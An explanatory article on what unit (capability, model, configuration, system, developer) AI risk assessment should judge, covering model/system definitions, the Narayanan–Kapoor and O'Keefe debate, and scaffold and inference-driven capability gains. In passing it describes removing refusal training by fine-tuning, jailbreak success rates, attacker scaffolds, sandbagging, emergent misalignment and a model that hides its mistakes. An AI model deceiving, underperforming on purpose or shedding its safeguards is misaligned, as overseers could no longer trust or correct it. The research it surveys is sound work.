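# Model, capability or whole system: choosing the unit of analysis in AI risk assessment

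## What a unit of analysis is, and which units are in use

AI risk assessment estimates how likely an artificial intelligence is to contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be. Developers do this before they release a product, and regulators, government institutes and outside testers also do this. Most current work concerns general-purpose AI, which learns from very large amounts of data and can do many jobs, such as writing, programming, analysing images or operating a computer. The unit of analysis is the thing to which the assessor assigns a result, such as "low risk" or "unsafe without further safeguards". It may be a trained model, one of the model's abilities, the product that customers use, or the company that makes the product.

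A release by the American developer Anthropic shows why the choice of unit matters. On 1 September 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one large language model. Fable is available for general use, with additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has a different level of safeguards. Anthropic had released the previous version in the same two forms in June. A spokesperson said in Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* that the products differed in what the safeguards would allow, not in what the model could do.

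An assessor asked how large "the risk" of a cyberattack is could assign it to the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) and give one answer for both products, Fable and Mythos, or assess each product separately and give two answers. Neither approach is a mistake.

Some results carry over from one product to the other. In its June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, such as deception or cooperation with a user's misuse, and inferred a similar level in Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. This inference is reasonable if such behaviour comes from the weights and the surrounding software does little to change it. Results from Mythos can't show how well Fable's filters resist attack, because Mythos runs without some of them.

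### The basic terms

A *model* consists of trained parameters and the architecture that uses them. A *system* is a model plus the components that make it usable, such as an interface, tools, filters and access rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A *scaffold* is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a way to work through many steps. A simple example is a program that passes a language model's sums to a calculator.

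A *safeguard* is a measure that reduces harmful use or behaviour. It can be inside the model, as when a developer trains the model to refuse requests for malicious software, or outside it, as with a filter that blocks an answer before it reaches the user.

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as guiding a novice through the laboratory steps of making a biological weapon. A first test may miss it, because a model that has the capability can still score low if it refuses, is badly prompted or deliberately underperforms. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore emphasizes *elicitation*, which means trying to get a model's best possible performance on a task. One elicitation method is to show the model a few solved examples before asking the real question.

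A *threshold* is a level above which a duty or restriction applies. Older safety-critical industries express it as a quantity of risk. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast this with AI developers, who mostly set thresholds at a capability, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. They object that capability is only a proxy for risk, because it leaves out, among other things, who is trying to cause harm and under what conditions. A capability threshold also fixes the unit of analysis in advance, since whoever applies it must report on one ability of one model.

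The word "risk" also needs qualifying. *Inherent risk* is the risk before safeguards are taken into account, such as the chance that the model behind Fable would help an intruder break into a bank's network if it ran with no filters. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards, such as the chance of the same break-in with Fable's filters on. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to a stated baseline, such as how much more likely the break-in becomes once Fable is on sale than if the intruder had only older models. Fable and Mythos have the same inherent risk but different residual risks.

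### Where the model ends and the system begins

The line between model and system is much less clear in official documents than it looks in the case of GPT-5 and ChatGPT. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, of which 37 met their criteria, and hand-searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms against 43 of "AI model", with some double counting between the two searches. The definitions of a model were often derivative. Some describe it only as a part of a system, and others define a special type, such as the general-purpose AI model, without first defining "model".

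Much of the confusion can be traced to changes in how "model" was defined. Most official definitions derive from those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which relied on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the textbook, a model is an agent's knowledge of how the world works. The agent uses it to predict what an action would lead to, and another part of the program chooses the action. The OECD kept roughly this meaning in 2019. The text of its 2022 framework still described the model as a representation, but the diagram put the model where the decision-making logic had been. By 2024 the OECD had widened the term to cover input-output functions in general, and Sun and colleagues find five different accounts of "model" in that year's memorandum alone.

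This matters mainly because the European Union's AI Act closely follows the OECD's definition of a system but gives different duties to the providers of models and the providers of systems. Those duties require a sharper line between the two than the OECD drew. The OECD wrote its definitions for non-binding documents, and the 2024 memorandum explicitly leaves liability aside.

Developers have not been consistent either. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still called its Gemini 3 Pro document a model card, although it covers product-level safety filtering.

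Sun and colleagues propose operational definitions for present-day neural networks only. A model is the trained parameters and their architecture, where architecture means only the exact specification of how those parameters turn inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models, an interface that exchanges inputs and outputs with an environment, and the configuration that connects these to any other components. A doubtful element belongs to the model only if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. They make an exception for architecture because parameters cannot compute anything without it.

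Weights pass this test, as does a fine-tuning adapter, a small set of trained parameters that a developer adds to an otherwise frozen model. A user's prompt fails because it is transient data. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the temperature setting (which affects how the model selects its next word) fail because neither contains parameters. A database that the model queries while answering belongs to the system, but training data falls within the scope of the model because it shaped the weights.

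Filters are important here and hard to classify. A filter made of hand-written rules is clearly outside the model. But many filters are trained, and the test counts these as part of the model "in some cases", while the same paper's discussion of EU law treats output filters as parts of the system. The paper's rule for composite models suggests a way to resolve this. Under that rule, trained parts form one model when they work together on a single inference and are of no use for it separately. A classifier that screens requests can work alone, so it is better understood as a second model within the system.

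On this reading, Fable and Mythos are one model in two systems. Semafor reported that the older Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards withheld from the new model, so the Fable 5 system contained at least two language models. Testing the new model alone would therefore not show what answers a Fable user receives on those subjects.

Sun and colleagues do not settle whether the tools available to an agent belong to the system, or how much retraining produces a new model. They note that the computing power used in retraining is a poor guide to whether the model is new, since a little fine-tuning can be enough to get around a model's safety guardrails. Courts and regulators have also drawn these boundaries in different places. Risk assessors can tolerate this uncertainty as long as they list the components that were present during the test.

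### The candidate units

Assessors can choose from at least seven units. The table lists them from smallest to largest, applies each to the Anthropic case and gives one decision that each unit serves.

| Unit | In the Anthropic case | A decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| One capability | Skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities | Whether this field needs extra safeguards |
| The model | The weights that Fable and Mythos share | Whether to publish the weights for download |
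| One configuration | Fable 5.1 with its filters, or Mythos 5.1 with its own | Which customers may use which version |
| The deployed system | Fable in live use, with its interface, fallback model and access rules | Whether the product may go on sale or stay in service |
| A group of agents | Many copies of Claude that divide up work and exchange messages | Which permissions and shared channels an operator allows |
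| The developer | Everything Anthropic trains, stores and runs, including for its own use | How closely a regulator supervises the company |
| All AI in use | Claude together with its rivals and every freely downloadable model | How much a government spends on public defences against misuse |

The model is the natural unit of analysis when assessing the risk of publishing weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters and access rules. Safeguards trained into the weights are included in the download, but the recipient can retrain the model to remove them.

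A configuration is easy to confuse with the deployed system. A tester usually receives a configuration, meaning a fixed version with stated settings, but the public may use something more varied. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe ChatGPT as a combination of models of different sizes and capabilities. In that case, a result for one configuration covers only part of what users encounter.

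The unit of analysis can also be a group of agents or a developer. Bengio and colleagues define a multi-agent system as a network of interacting agents that may adapt to each other's behaviour and goals, so tests of a single agent can miss what the group does. Assessing the developer covers matters that no product test would show, such as whether the company employs enough people with the right expertise.

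The term "systemic risk" can refer to different units of analysis, either a whole society or a model. Bengio and colleagues use it for harms that come from the widespread use of AI across society, such as disruption of the labour market, whereas the EU AI Act uses it for risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

### Boundary and division

An assessor chooses both where to draw the outer boundary, which determines what the assessment includes, and how finely to divide what lies inside it. Ordering the units by size hides the fact that these are two separate choices. Going from the model to the deployed system, and then to the developer, moves the boundary outward. Going from the model to one capability keeps the boundary in place and divides the model's abilities into parts.

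The choice of boundary and the choice of divisions within it are independent. Developers commonly draw a narrow boundary around the model and divide its abilities into biology, cyberattack and autonomous operation. An estimate of all the jobs that AI will displace in a country has a very wide boundary and may have no divisions. A company could also report on everything it runs, divided by product and by threat.

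Two methods that the Frontier Model Forum describes can share the same boundary but differ in division. A bottleneck assessment checks whether a model has one skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as coaching a novice through laboratory work. A threat simulation has people carry out a long sequence of steps from an imagined attack, with and without the model, and compares their success. Both can estimate the model's risk before safeguards. The bottleneck assessment depends on the experts having identified the right obstacle, an assumption the simulation largely avoids because it does not isolate one step. Testers can also use a simulation to check whether proposed safeguards are adequate, which extends the boundary to include the safeguards without changing the division.

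Setting the boundary of an assessment and dividing it into parts can lead to different errors. A boundary that is too narrow leaves out a cause of harm, as when a tester examines a bare model and misses what a scaffold adds. Testing capabilities separately can miss how they combine. If an attack needs some biology and some programming, the result for each may look unremarkable. Running more capability tests does not account for a missing scaffold, and widening the assessment to the whole product does not combine results that testers scored separately.

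Drawing the boundary is often the harder of the two. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier AI products are modular, that companies reuse and fine-tune each other's models, and that one firm may be developer, supplier and user at once. They find little guidance on where to draw the boundary, and no standard way to list the components a product depends on or to say who is responsible where those components meet. An assessor who has chosen the deployed system as the unit may therefore lack a complete account of what it contains.

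## Whether safety can be a property of a model

A test of a model on its own helps with a decision about a product only if the result still holds when people use the product. *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that results about safety mostly do not hold in this way. It criticises the assumption that safety is a property of the model itself, like its number of parameters. Narayanan and Kapoor saw this assumption behind much of the field's work: companies tested models for harmful outputs before release, researchers tried to make trained refusals harder to break, and policymakers looked for an amount of training compute above which a model becomes dangerous.

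### The argument from missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on facts outside the model, such as who receives the output and what they do with it. They add that the model often has no access to those facts, because someone who wants to misuse it can withhold them. They conclude that an assessor who examines only the model cannot settle most questions about misuse, and that a developer cannot prevent most misuse by changing only the model.

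Phishing, in which an attacker uses a deceptive email to get access to someone's accounts or computer, is their clearest example. In small tests of their own, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person. But the text of such an email can be ordinary, such as a message telling an employee that a project deadline is near and asking them to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all, including marketing emails.

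Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on how to create pathogens was readily available online. The hard parts for an attacker were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or becoming infected, and spreading the pathogen. A model might help with these steps, but most of the questions an attacker would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so the model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping.

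For disinformation, they imagine a model that never writes a false sentence. They cite research that found true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could therefore ask the model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

None of these cases requires a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's trained refusals. Better refusal training therefore does not answer the argument, which would apply even to a model whose refusals never failed.

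The essay's claim is narrower than its title and mainly concerns misuse, including non-malicious misuse such as a student cheating on homework. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking (when a model finds an unintended way to score well on its task). They accept that studying the model makes sense when the harm comes from wrong answers, for example about an election. They also allow two exceptions within misuse. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. The second exception seems weaker, because a licence can make it lawful to reproduce the same passage.

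### Abilities the model lacks

The premise that harm depends on facts outside the model fails when the model lacks the relevant ability. A model that cannot write a working computer virus cannot supply one to any user, whether a criminal or a police laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor write that testers should not expect to learn whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. That is true of misuse in general, but the answer can be no for a specific misuse.

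Some AI researchers have borrowed the *safety case* from older industries, where it means a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. In an "inability" argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), three safety engineers at the University of York, doubt how strong such an argument can be when nobody fully understands the model. According to an essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, adversarial testing can reveal weaknesses but cannot guarantee that there are none.

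Both objections are about the evidence and leave the logic intact, since a real inability does carry over to every context. But "any realistic setting" includes settings in which an attacker adds tools or a scaffold that raises the model's performance, so even this argument, the most model-centred one, needs some account of what people could build around the model.

A developer can also try to make a model incapable of something. *Position* (2026), a paper on what it calls capability control, describes three places to do so: the training data, the weights or internal representations, and the safeguards around the deployed model. The paper recommends combining them because each fails in its own ways when used alone. Two of the open problems it lists are the dual-use nature of knowledge and compositional generalization, in which a model combines pieces of permitted knowledge into an ability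 that the developer meant to exclude. The bioengineering example shows why dual use is a problem for the developer, since an attacker and a biologist need much of the same knowledge.

Claims that models cannot do something also apply only to the models of their time. The essay's remarks on biology describe the models of early 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed a study in which OpenAI compared access to biological information through a language model with access through the internet. They praised the comparison but objected that making a weapon takes far more than a few hours of searching, and that the study did not show whether AI could help someone get a laboratory, reagents and equipment. Later that year, OpenAI rated its o1 model "low" or "medium" in each of its categories of catastrophic risk, which include biological weapons. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos 5 without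 safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

An assessor can therefore no longer assume that a leading model adds little beyond a search engine. The argument about context still holds, because an attacker's questions resemble a biologist's, and the resemblance matters more as the answers become more useful.

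### Facts the model does not have

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that one query can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it and why, and that safety systems lack this information. It proposes verifying users and giving only verified ones access to dual-use outputs. A virologist with a confirmed post at a laboratory might get an answer that an anonymous customer would not. The proposal is only a high-level framework, but if it works, it supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the missing information comes from an identity check, which is part of the system rather than the model.

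An account's history also provides context. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an analyst reviewing an account may have hundreds of queries to go on, while a model has to judge a single request. The analyst can also work backwards from a real attack, such as a disinformation campaign that used text from the model. They consider this much easier than building safety into the model.

However, the model does not always lack the relevant facts, because many requests reveal their purpose. Someone who asks for a message that impersonates a named bank and collects passwords has supplied most of the context, and a refusal will stop at least the careless attacker. The model also lacks less context when the user hands over more of the work. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wanted early warning of AI that could scan a target's social media, write the phishing email, take over the account, copy out information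 and hide the traces. An agent that did all of this would process nearly all the context that a model writing a single email lacks, although an attacker could hide the purpose again with some extra effort by splitting the job across separate sessions.

A model can also follow a sensible policy without access to the facts of each case. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule. A reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person depicted has consented, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing all intimate images. They agreed and corrected the text, but added that many developers do refuse all nudity and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any email would be hard to justify.

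The reasoning can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose that a share *p* of requests of some type is harmful, that answering a harmful request does harm *H*, and that answering a legitimate one brings benefit *B*. If the model cannot tell the two apart, refusing all of them is better than answering all of them when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

In an invented example, complying with a harmful request does 100 units of harm and complying with a legitimate one brings 1 unit of benefit. If one email request in 1,000 is harmful, the expected harm per request is 0.1 and the expected benefit is about 1, so the model should write emails. If one request in five for an intimate image lacks consent and the other values stay the same, the expected harm is 20 and the expected benefit is 0.8, so the model should refuse. The developer can train that refusal into the weights. But estimating how often requests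 are harmful, and how much harm they do, requires knowledge of users and victims that examining the weights would not reveal.

### O'Keefe's reply

A safeguard can therefore belong in the model even when the evidence for it comes from elsewhere. This helps to interpret the best-known reply to the essay, "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property", which Cullen O'Keefe published in his newsletter *Jural Networks* in May 2024. O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, thought that Narayanan and Kapoor had made several important points and some mistaken ones. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the setting in which people use it. He thinks finding the best place takes skill and careful thought, and he sees no use in blanket statements that rule out either level.

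Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with O'Keefe less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and say that red teaming and alignment remain useful, and O'Keefe accepts that many safeguards belong outside the model. The two sides also use "model property" in different senses. O'Keefe means that a developer can sometimes improve safety by changing the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also mean that an assessor can seldom learn whether a use is safe by studying the model. Both claims can be true of the same case, as they are for intimate images.

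O'Keefe is right about interventions, and the blanket refusal of nudity is one of the best examples for his side. But his reply does not show that testing the model can reveal how much harm will follow from its release. The remaining dispute is about how often the model is the best place to intervene. Counting cases would not settle it, because one type of misuse that could kill thousands of people may matter more than a hundred types of spam.

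### Weights without their system

The case for assessing the model itself is strongest for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters and access rules. *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that the developer usually cannot monitor or log how these models are used either. A user who lacks the skill to remove the refusal training can download a copy that someone else has already stripped of it.

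If a model's refusals can be removed, an assessor advising on whether to publish its weights has to consider what the model can do without them. Refusal training is also then a poor defence for the developer to rely on, and changing what the model learns may last longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is sharply critical of model-centred governance, but it cites work from the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that measures applied to the training data may be highly effective against certain harms from open-weight models.

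Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that open and closed release might not differ much in safety if the defences have to be outside the model anyway. But they noted that the developer of a closed model can monitor queries, and they wanted a separate comparison for each misuse, based on its marginal risk. Their suggestion is plausible for phishing, since an email scanner works the same way whoever wrote the message. It is much less convincing for a misuse with weak defences downstream, where the developer's monitoring may be one of the few obstacles.

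### Dispositions in the weights

A tendency to deceive is a different kind of problem from phishing. The argument from missing context treats the model as a tool that people can misuse because its refusals are based on too little information. If the model itself tends to mislead its users, the harm comes from the weights, and every copy has the same tendency. Anthropic relied on this when it inferred from its tests of Mythos 5 that Fable 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour.

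Research on fine-tuning supports the idea that such tendencies are general features of a model. Owain Evans's group reports that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misaligned across a broad range of situations, and that models can pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in data. A product team that tested only its own application could miss the misalignment, because the bad behaviour may appear in situations unrelated to the task that caused it.

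How often a disposition leads to harm still depends on where people use the model. The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the learned algorithm itself, without waiting for a failure to appear in a test. This is about as close as anyone comes to reading safety off the weights. Even so, ARC's example of what such a method would estimate is a model's expected loss *on a distribution*, which means that someone has to specify how likely each input is. In simplified form, the probability of failure is

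*P* = Σ *D*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

where *f*(*x*) is the chance that the model fails on input *x*, *D*(*x*) is the chance that *x* occurs, and the sum runs over all inputs. The weights largely determine *f*, while the deployment determines *D*.

Suppose a model hides its mistakes whenever a task has an impossible deadline, and never otherwise. In an office where one task in 10,000 has such a deadline, it hides mistakes in 0.01% of tasks. In an office where one task in 50 does, the same model hides mistakes in 2% of tasks, which is 200 times as often. Testing the model can reveal this tendency, but estimating how often it will hide mistakes also requires knowing how common impossible deadlines are in the office.

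### What safety engineers mean by safety

Engineers in older industries reached a similar view long before large language models existed. Nancy Leveson, who teaches aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *Engineering a Safer World*, as quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), that safety is "a system property, not a component property". On her account, safety is *emergent*, meaning it arises from how the parts interact and nobody can find it by inspecting one part.

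Programmers at a chemical plant had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. The computer sounded the alarm and held the flow at its low level. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere, even though every component, including the software, had worked as specified.

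Leveson separates safety from reliability, the probability that a component does what its specification requires. Leveson's 2026 paper *Safety-III* gives the example of a person who fires a gun in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is safe only in the desert. By this standard, the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses in a fixed test is closer to a measure of reliability than of safety. It shows how consistently the model follows a rule, but not whether the rule prevents harm.

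The analogy has limits. Leveson writes mainly about systems that someone designs and manages as a whole, whereas an attacker who downloads a model assembles their own system. The properties of components can also matter in her approach. She aims to eliminate, mitigate or control hazards, and one way to eliminate a hazard is to replace a dangerous material with a harmless one. The closest equivalent in AI is a model that never acquires a dangerous skill.

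McDermid and colleagues apply the distinction to AI. In the traditional approach, which they call *downstream safety*, engineers assess a product in the place where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. If the same robot is used in a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work. In what the paper calls *upstream safety*, developers of general-purpose AI assess a model's capabilities largely without reference to a particular use.

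Car makers have tried something similar to upstream assessment. One automotive standard lets engineers analyse a "safety element out of context", a part whose final use they do not yet know. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult in practice. They describe a flat electric motor that a manufacturer might fit at each wheel, on the rear axle with one more for each front wheel, or only at the rear. Covering every arrangement was more complicated than analysing one actual design, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than the motor has arrangements.

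McDermid and colleagues still see value in upstream work, which can tell downstream engineers what kinds of failure to look for. If tests show that a model performs worse on inputs unlike its training data, the engineers of a self-driving car can ask whether the differences between French and German road signs would send the car on an unsafe path. Some upstream findings also matter across many uses. McDermid and colleagues compare the capability thresholds in Google DeepMind's safety framework to "particular risks" in aviation, such as an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. They describe upstream safety as both a contributor to downstream safety and a field in its own right. Regulators for shipping or medicine would examine AI in their own sectors, while a national AI regulator would handle direct uses such as election interference and failures that affect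 several sectors.

Dividing the work between the two levels is more useful than choosing one of them. It also exposes a weakness in the upstream evidence. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, while jailbreaks have succeeded in tens of percent of attempts in tests of AI models. That rate looks very far from acceptable, though they add that whether it is acceptable depends on the context of use, which the developers' frameworks mostly leave out.

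### The sociotechnical position

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay extends the system to include people and institutions. On this *sociotechnical* view, harm comes from the combination of software, users, organisations, laws and public services, so an assessor has to study them together. The essay separates a *hazard*, a possibility of future harm, from a *harm*, damage that people suffer. Overall harm may not fall even if each company in a supply chain reduces the hazards of its own component.

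Hurricane Katrina is the essay's main illustration. The levee failures led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But nearly 1,400 people died, and their deaths also had to do with weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which a better levee does not repair. For AI, the essay recommends starting from a harm and working back to the places where someone could prevent it. It favours the *use case* as the unit of analysis, as in US federal guidance that tells agencies to assess a specific use of AI in their work. It also notes that output tests can miss some problems. For example, very long conversations with a chatbot can make its safety training less effective, and developers did not anticipate that people would use the product this way.

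Narayanan and Kapoor, like the Knight essay, are wary of leaving the assessment to developers. A developer that finds a forbidden output can train it away and avoid bad press. But a developer that builds the most powerful attack it can around its own model may find a danger it can't fix, so it has a reason not to look. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead such tests, and the Knight essay also calls for outside experts to help decide where to act.

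The use case works well as a unit of analysis for a hospital or a government agency, which knows what it wants the software for. It is much harder to apply when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because most of the uses do not exist yet and attackers will not describe theirs. The levee example has the same limit. Many things besides the levee affected how many people died, but the height of water it could withstand was still a property of the levee, and engineers could determine it before the storm.

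### What the model alone can settle

As with the levee, an assessor can tell from the model what its weights do under stated conditions. The assessor needs other evidence to determine how often those conditions occur or what happens afterwards.

| Question | What tests of the model can show | What else the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model provide a specified dangerous skill? | A great deal, if elicitation is thorough | The tools and retraining an attacker could add |
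| Can it produce abuse imagery or memorised text? | Whether the weights can produce it | For a product, how well the filters block it |
| Does it tend to deceive? | Its behaviour in the situations tested | How often such situations arise in use |
| Is this particular request malicious? | Little, unless the wording reveals it | The user's identity, purpose and account history |
| How much phishing will the model cause? | How persuasive its emails are | The number of attackers and the quality of email defences |
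| Is it safe to use in this hospital? | Its error rate on similar cases | The patients, the staff and their procedures |

Testers learn more about risk when a model lacks a dangerous skill than when it has one. If they confirm that the model lacks the skill even with good tools and further training, they have ruled out that route to harm for every product built on the same weights. Finding the skill shows only that harm is possible, because its likelihood will depend on safeguards, users and outside defences, which may differ between products.

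## How a model's capability depends on the system around it

To find out whether a model lacks a dangerous skill, an assessor has to run it, and nobody can run a model by itself. A language model takes text and returns a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To get an answer, the assessor has to supply a prompt and choose a rule for picking tokens, such as always taking the most likely one. Sun and colleagues place the prompt and the temperature setting outside the model, so by their definitions even the simplest test examines a small system.

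These choices can change the score a lot. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 multiplications of six-digit numbers. The model may get few of them right if it is prompted to answer immediately. It will probably do better if it can write out its working, and it should get nearly all of them right if it can use a calculator. The tester then has three scores for the same weights, and the weights alone give no reason to treat any one of them as the model's true arithmetic ability.

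### The best score over all systems

Developers usually try many prompts and settings before they publish a score, and they have good reason to publish the best one. The score reported for a model *m* is therefore roughly a maximum:

*R*(*m*) ≈ max { *φ*(*s*) : *s* ∈ *S*(*m*) }.

Here *S*(*m*) is the set of all systems that someone could build on the model, and *φ*(*s*) is the score of one such system. The rules of a test often make the set smaller, as when a mathematics benchmark forbids calculators. There is less reason to forbid anything in a test for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker will use whatever works.

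The formula describes an ideal, since no tester can try every system in *S*(*m*), and some of them depend on techniques that nobody has invented yet. If *T* is the set of systems that the tester did try, the best score in *T* can't be higher than the best score in *S*(*m*), so a real test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. A success proves that the model has the ability, provided the tester has repeated the task often enough to rule out luck, but a failure may mean only that the tester did not find the right system.

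*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In the first published results of one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a type of flaw in which a program writes more data than its memory area can hold. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them in one attempt and 100% when allowed several. An assessor who had taken the 5% as the model's upper limit would have underestimated it by a factor of 20.

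A model can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network meant to measure how well a model can attack industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office IT part of the network and did not complete the exercise, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would attack the industrial equipment.

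Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests of behaviour cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has found the model's best performance. They add that a model which narrowly fails every part of a task might still acquire the missing skill from material in its prompt. This is a serious problem for the inability arguments that some developers use in safety cases. It is less serious if the assessor only needs to know what a particular group of people could do with the model, rather than the most the model could do.

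### Three sources of gain

In *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, examine how far capability can rise without a better model. They call an improvement that does not come from the base model a *non-model gain* and describe three types that already matter.

*Inference gain* comes from using more computing power while the model works on a task. The model can reason for longer before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best one. Repeated attempts are especially useful when success is easy to recognise. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The true figure would be lower, because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places.

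More computing power did not help earlier models nearly as much. Goemans and colleagues say models became better at using long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. They report that a new technique for combining attempts let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

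AISI found that models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks it tested only when the token budget reached 10 million or more, and a few of these needed up to 50 million. A tester with a budget below 10 million would have recorded all of them as failures. AISI also reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same amount to the success rate. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but uses 50 times as many extra tokens. AISI cautions that its samples were too small for precise success rates.

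*Systems gain* comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, careful prompts, memory or a program that coordinates several copies. A tool can take over an operation that the model does badly. A scaffold can return the result of each step to the model, which lets it detect a mistake and try something else. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% is a systems gain. The further rise to 100% adds an inference gain, because reaching 100% took several attempts.

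Goemans and colleagues use Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, as their main example. They describe it as the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown vulnerability. They think a few products built on leading models extend what AI can do, though most do not. Attackers can build such systems too. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code. The design of a scaffold spreads freely once someone publishes it, even if the model's weights stay on a company's servers.

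*Asset gain* comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers do not have, such as classified data, specialised equipment, or a government's list of undisclosed software vulnerabilities. A model that is poor at finding vulnerabilities but good at exploiting them would be far more useful to an agency that already had such a list.

There is little direct evidence on the size of asset gains, because people who hold restricted assets seldom publish what they do with them. Goemans and colleagues point instead to research in which a specialised dataset improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. That research did not use restricted data, and its largest estimates are doubtful, so the figure suggests that asset gains could be large but does not measure them.

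### Measuring the gains

The thousandfold figure comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, the earlier attempt to measure gains of this kind. They wanted to compare improvements on very different benchmarks, so they converted each one into training compute. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with an enhancement as a model trained with compute *C*′ performs without it, then

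compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

One of the enhancements was Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. On those questions, the fine-tuning therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, while taking about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

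| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
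| An agent scaffold | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 |
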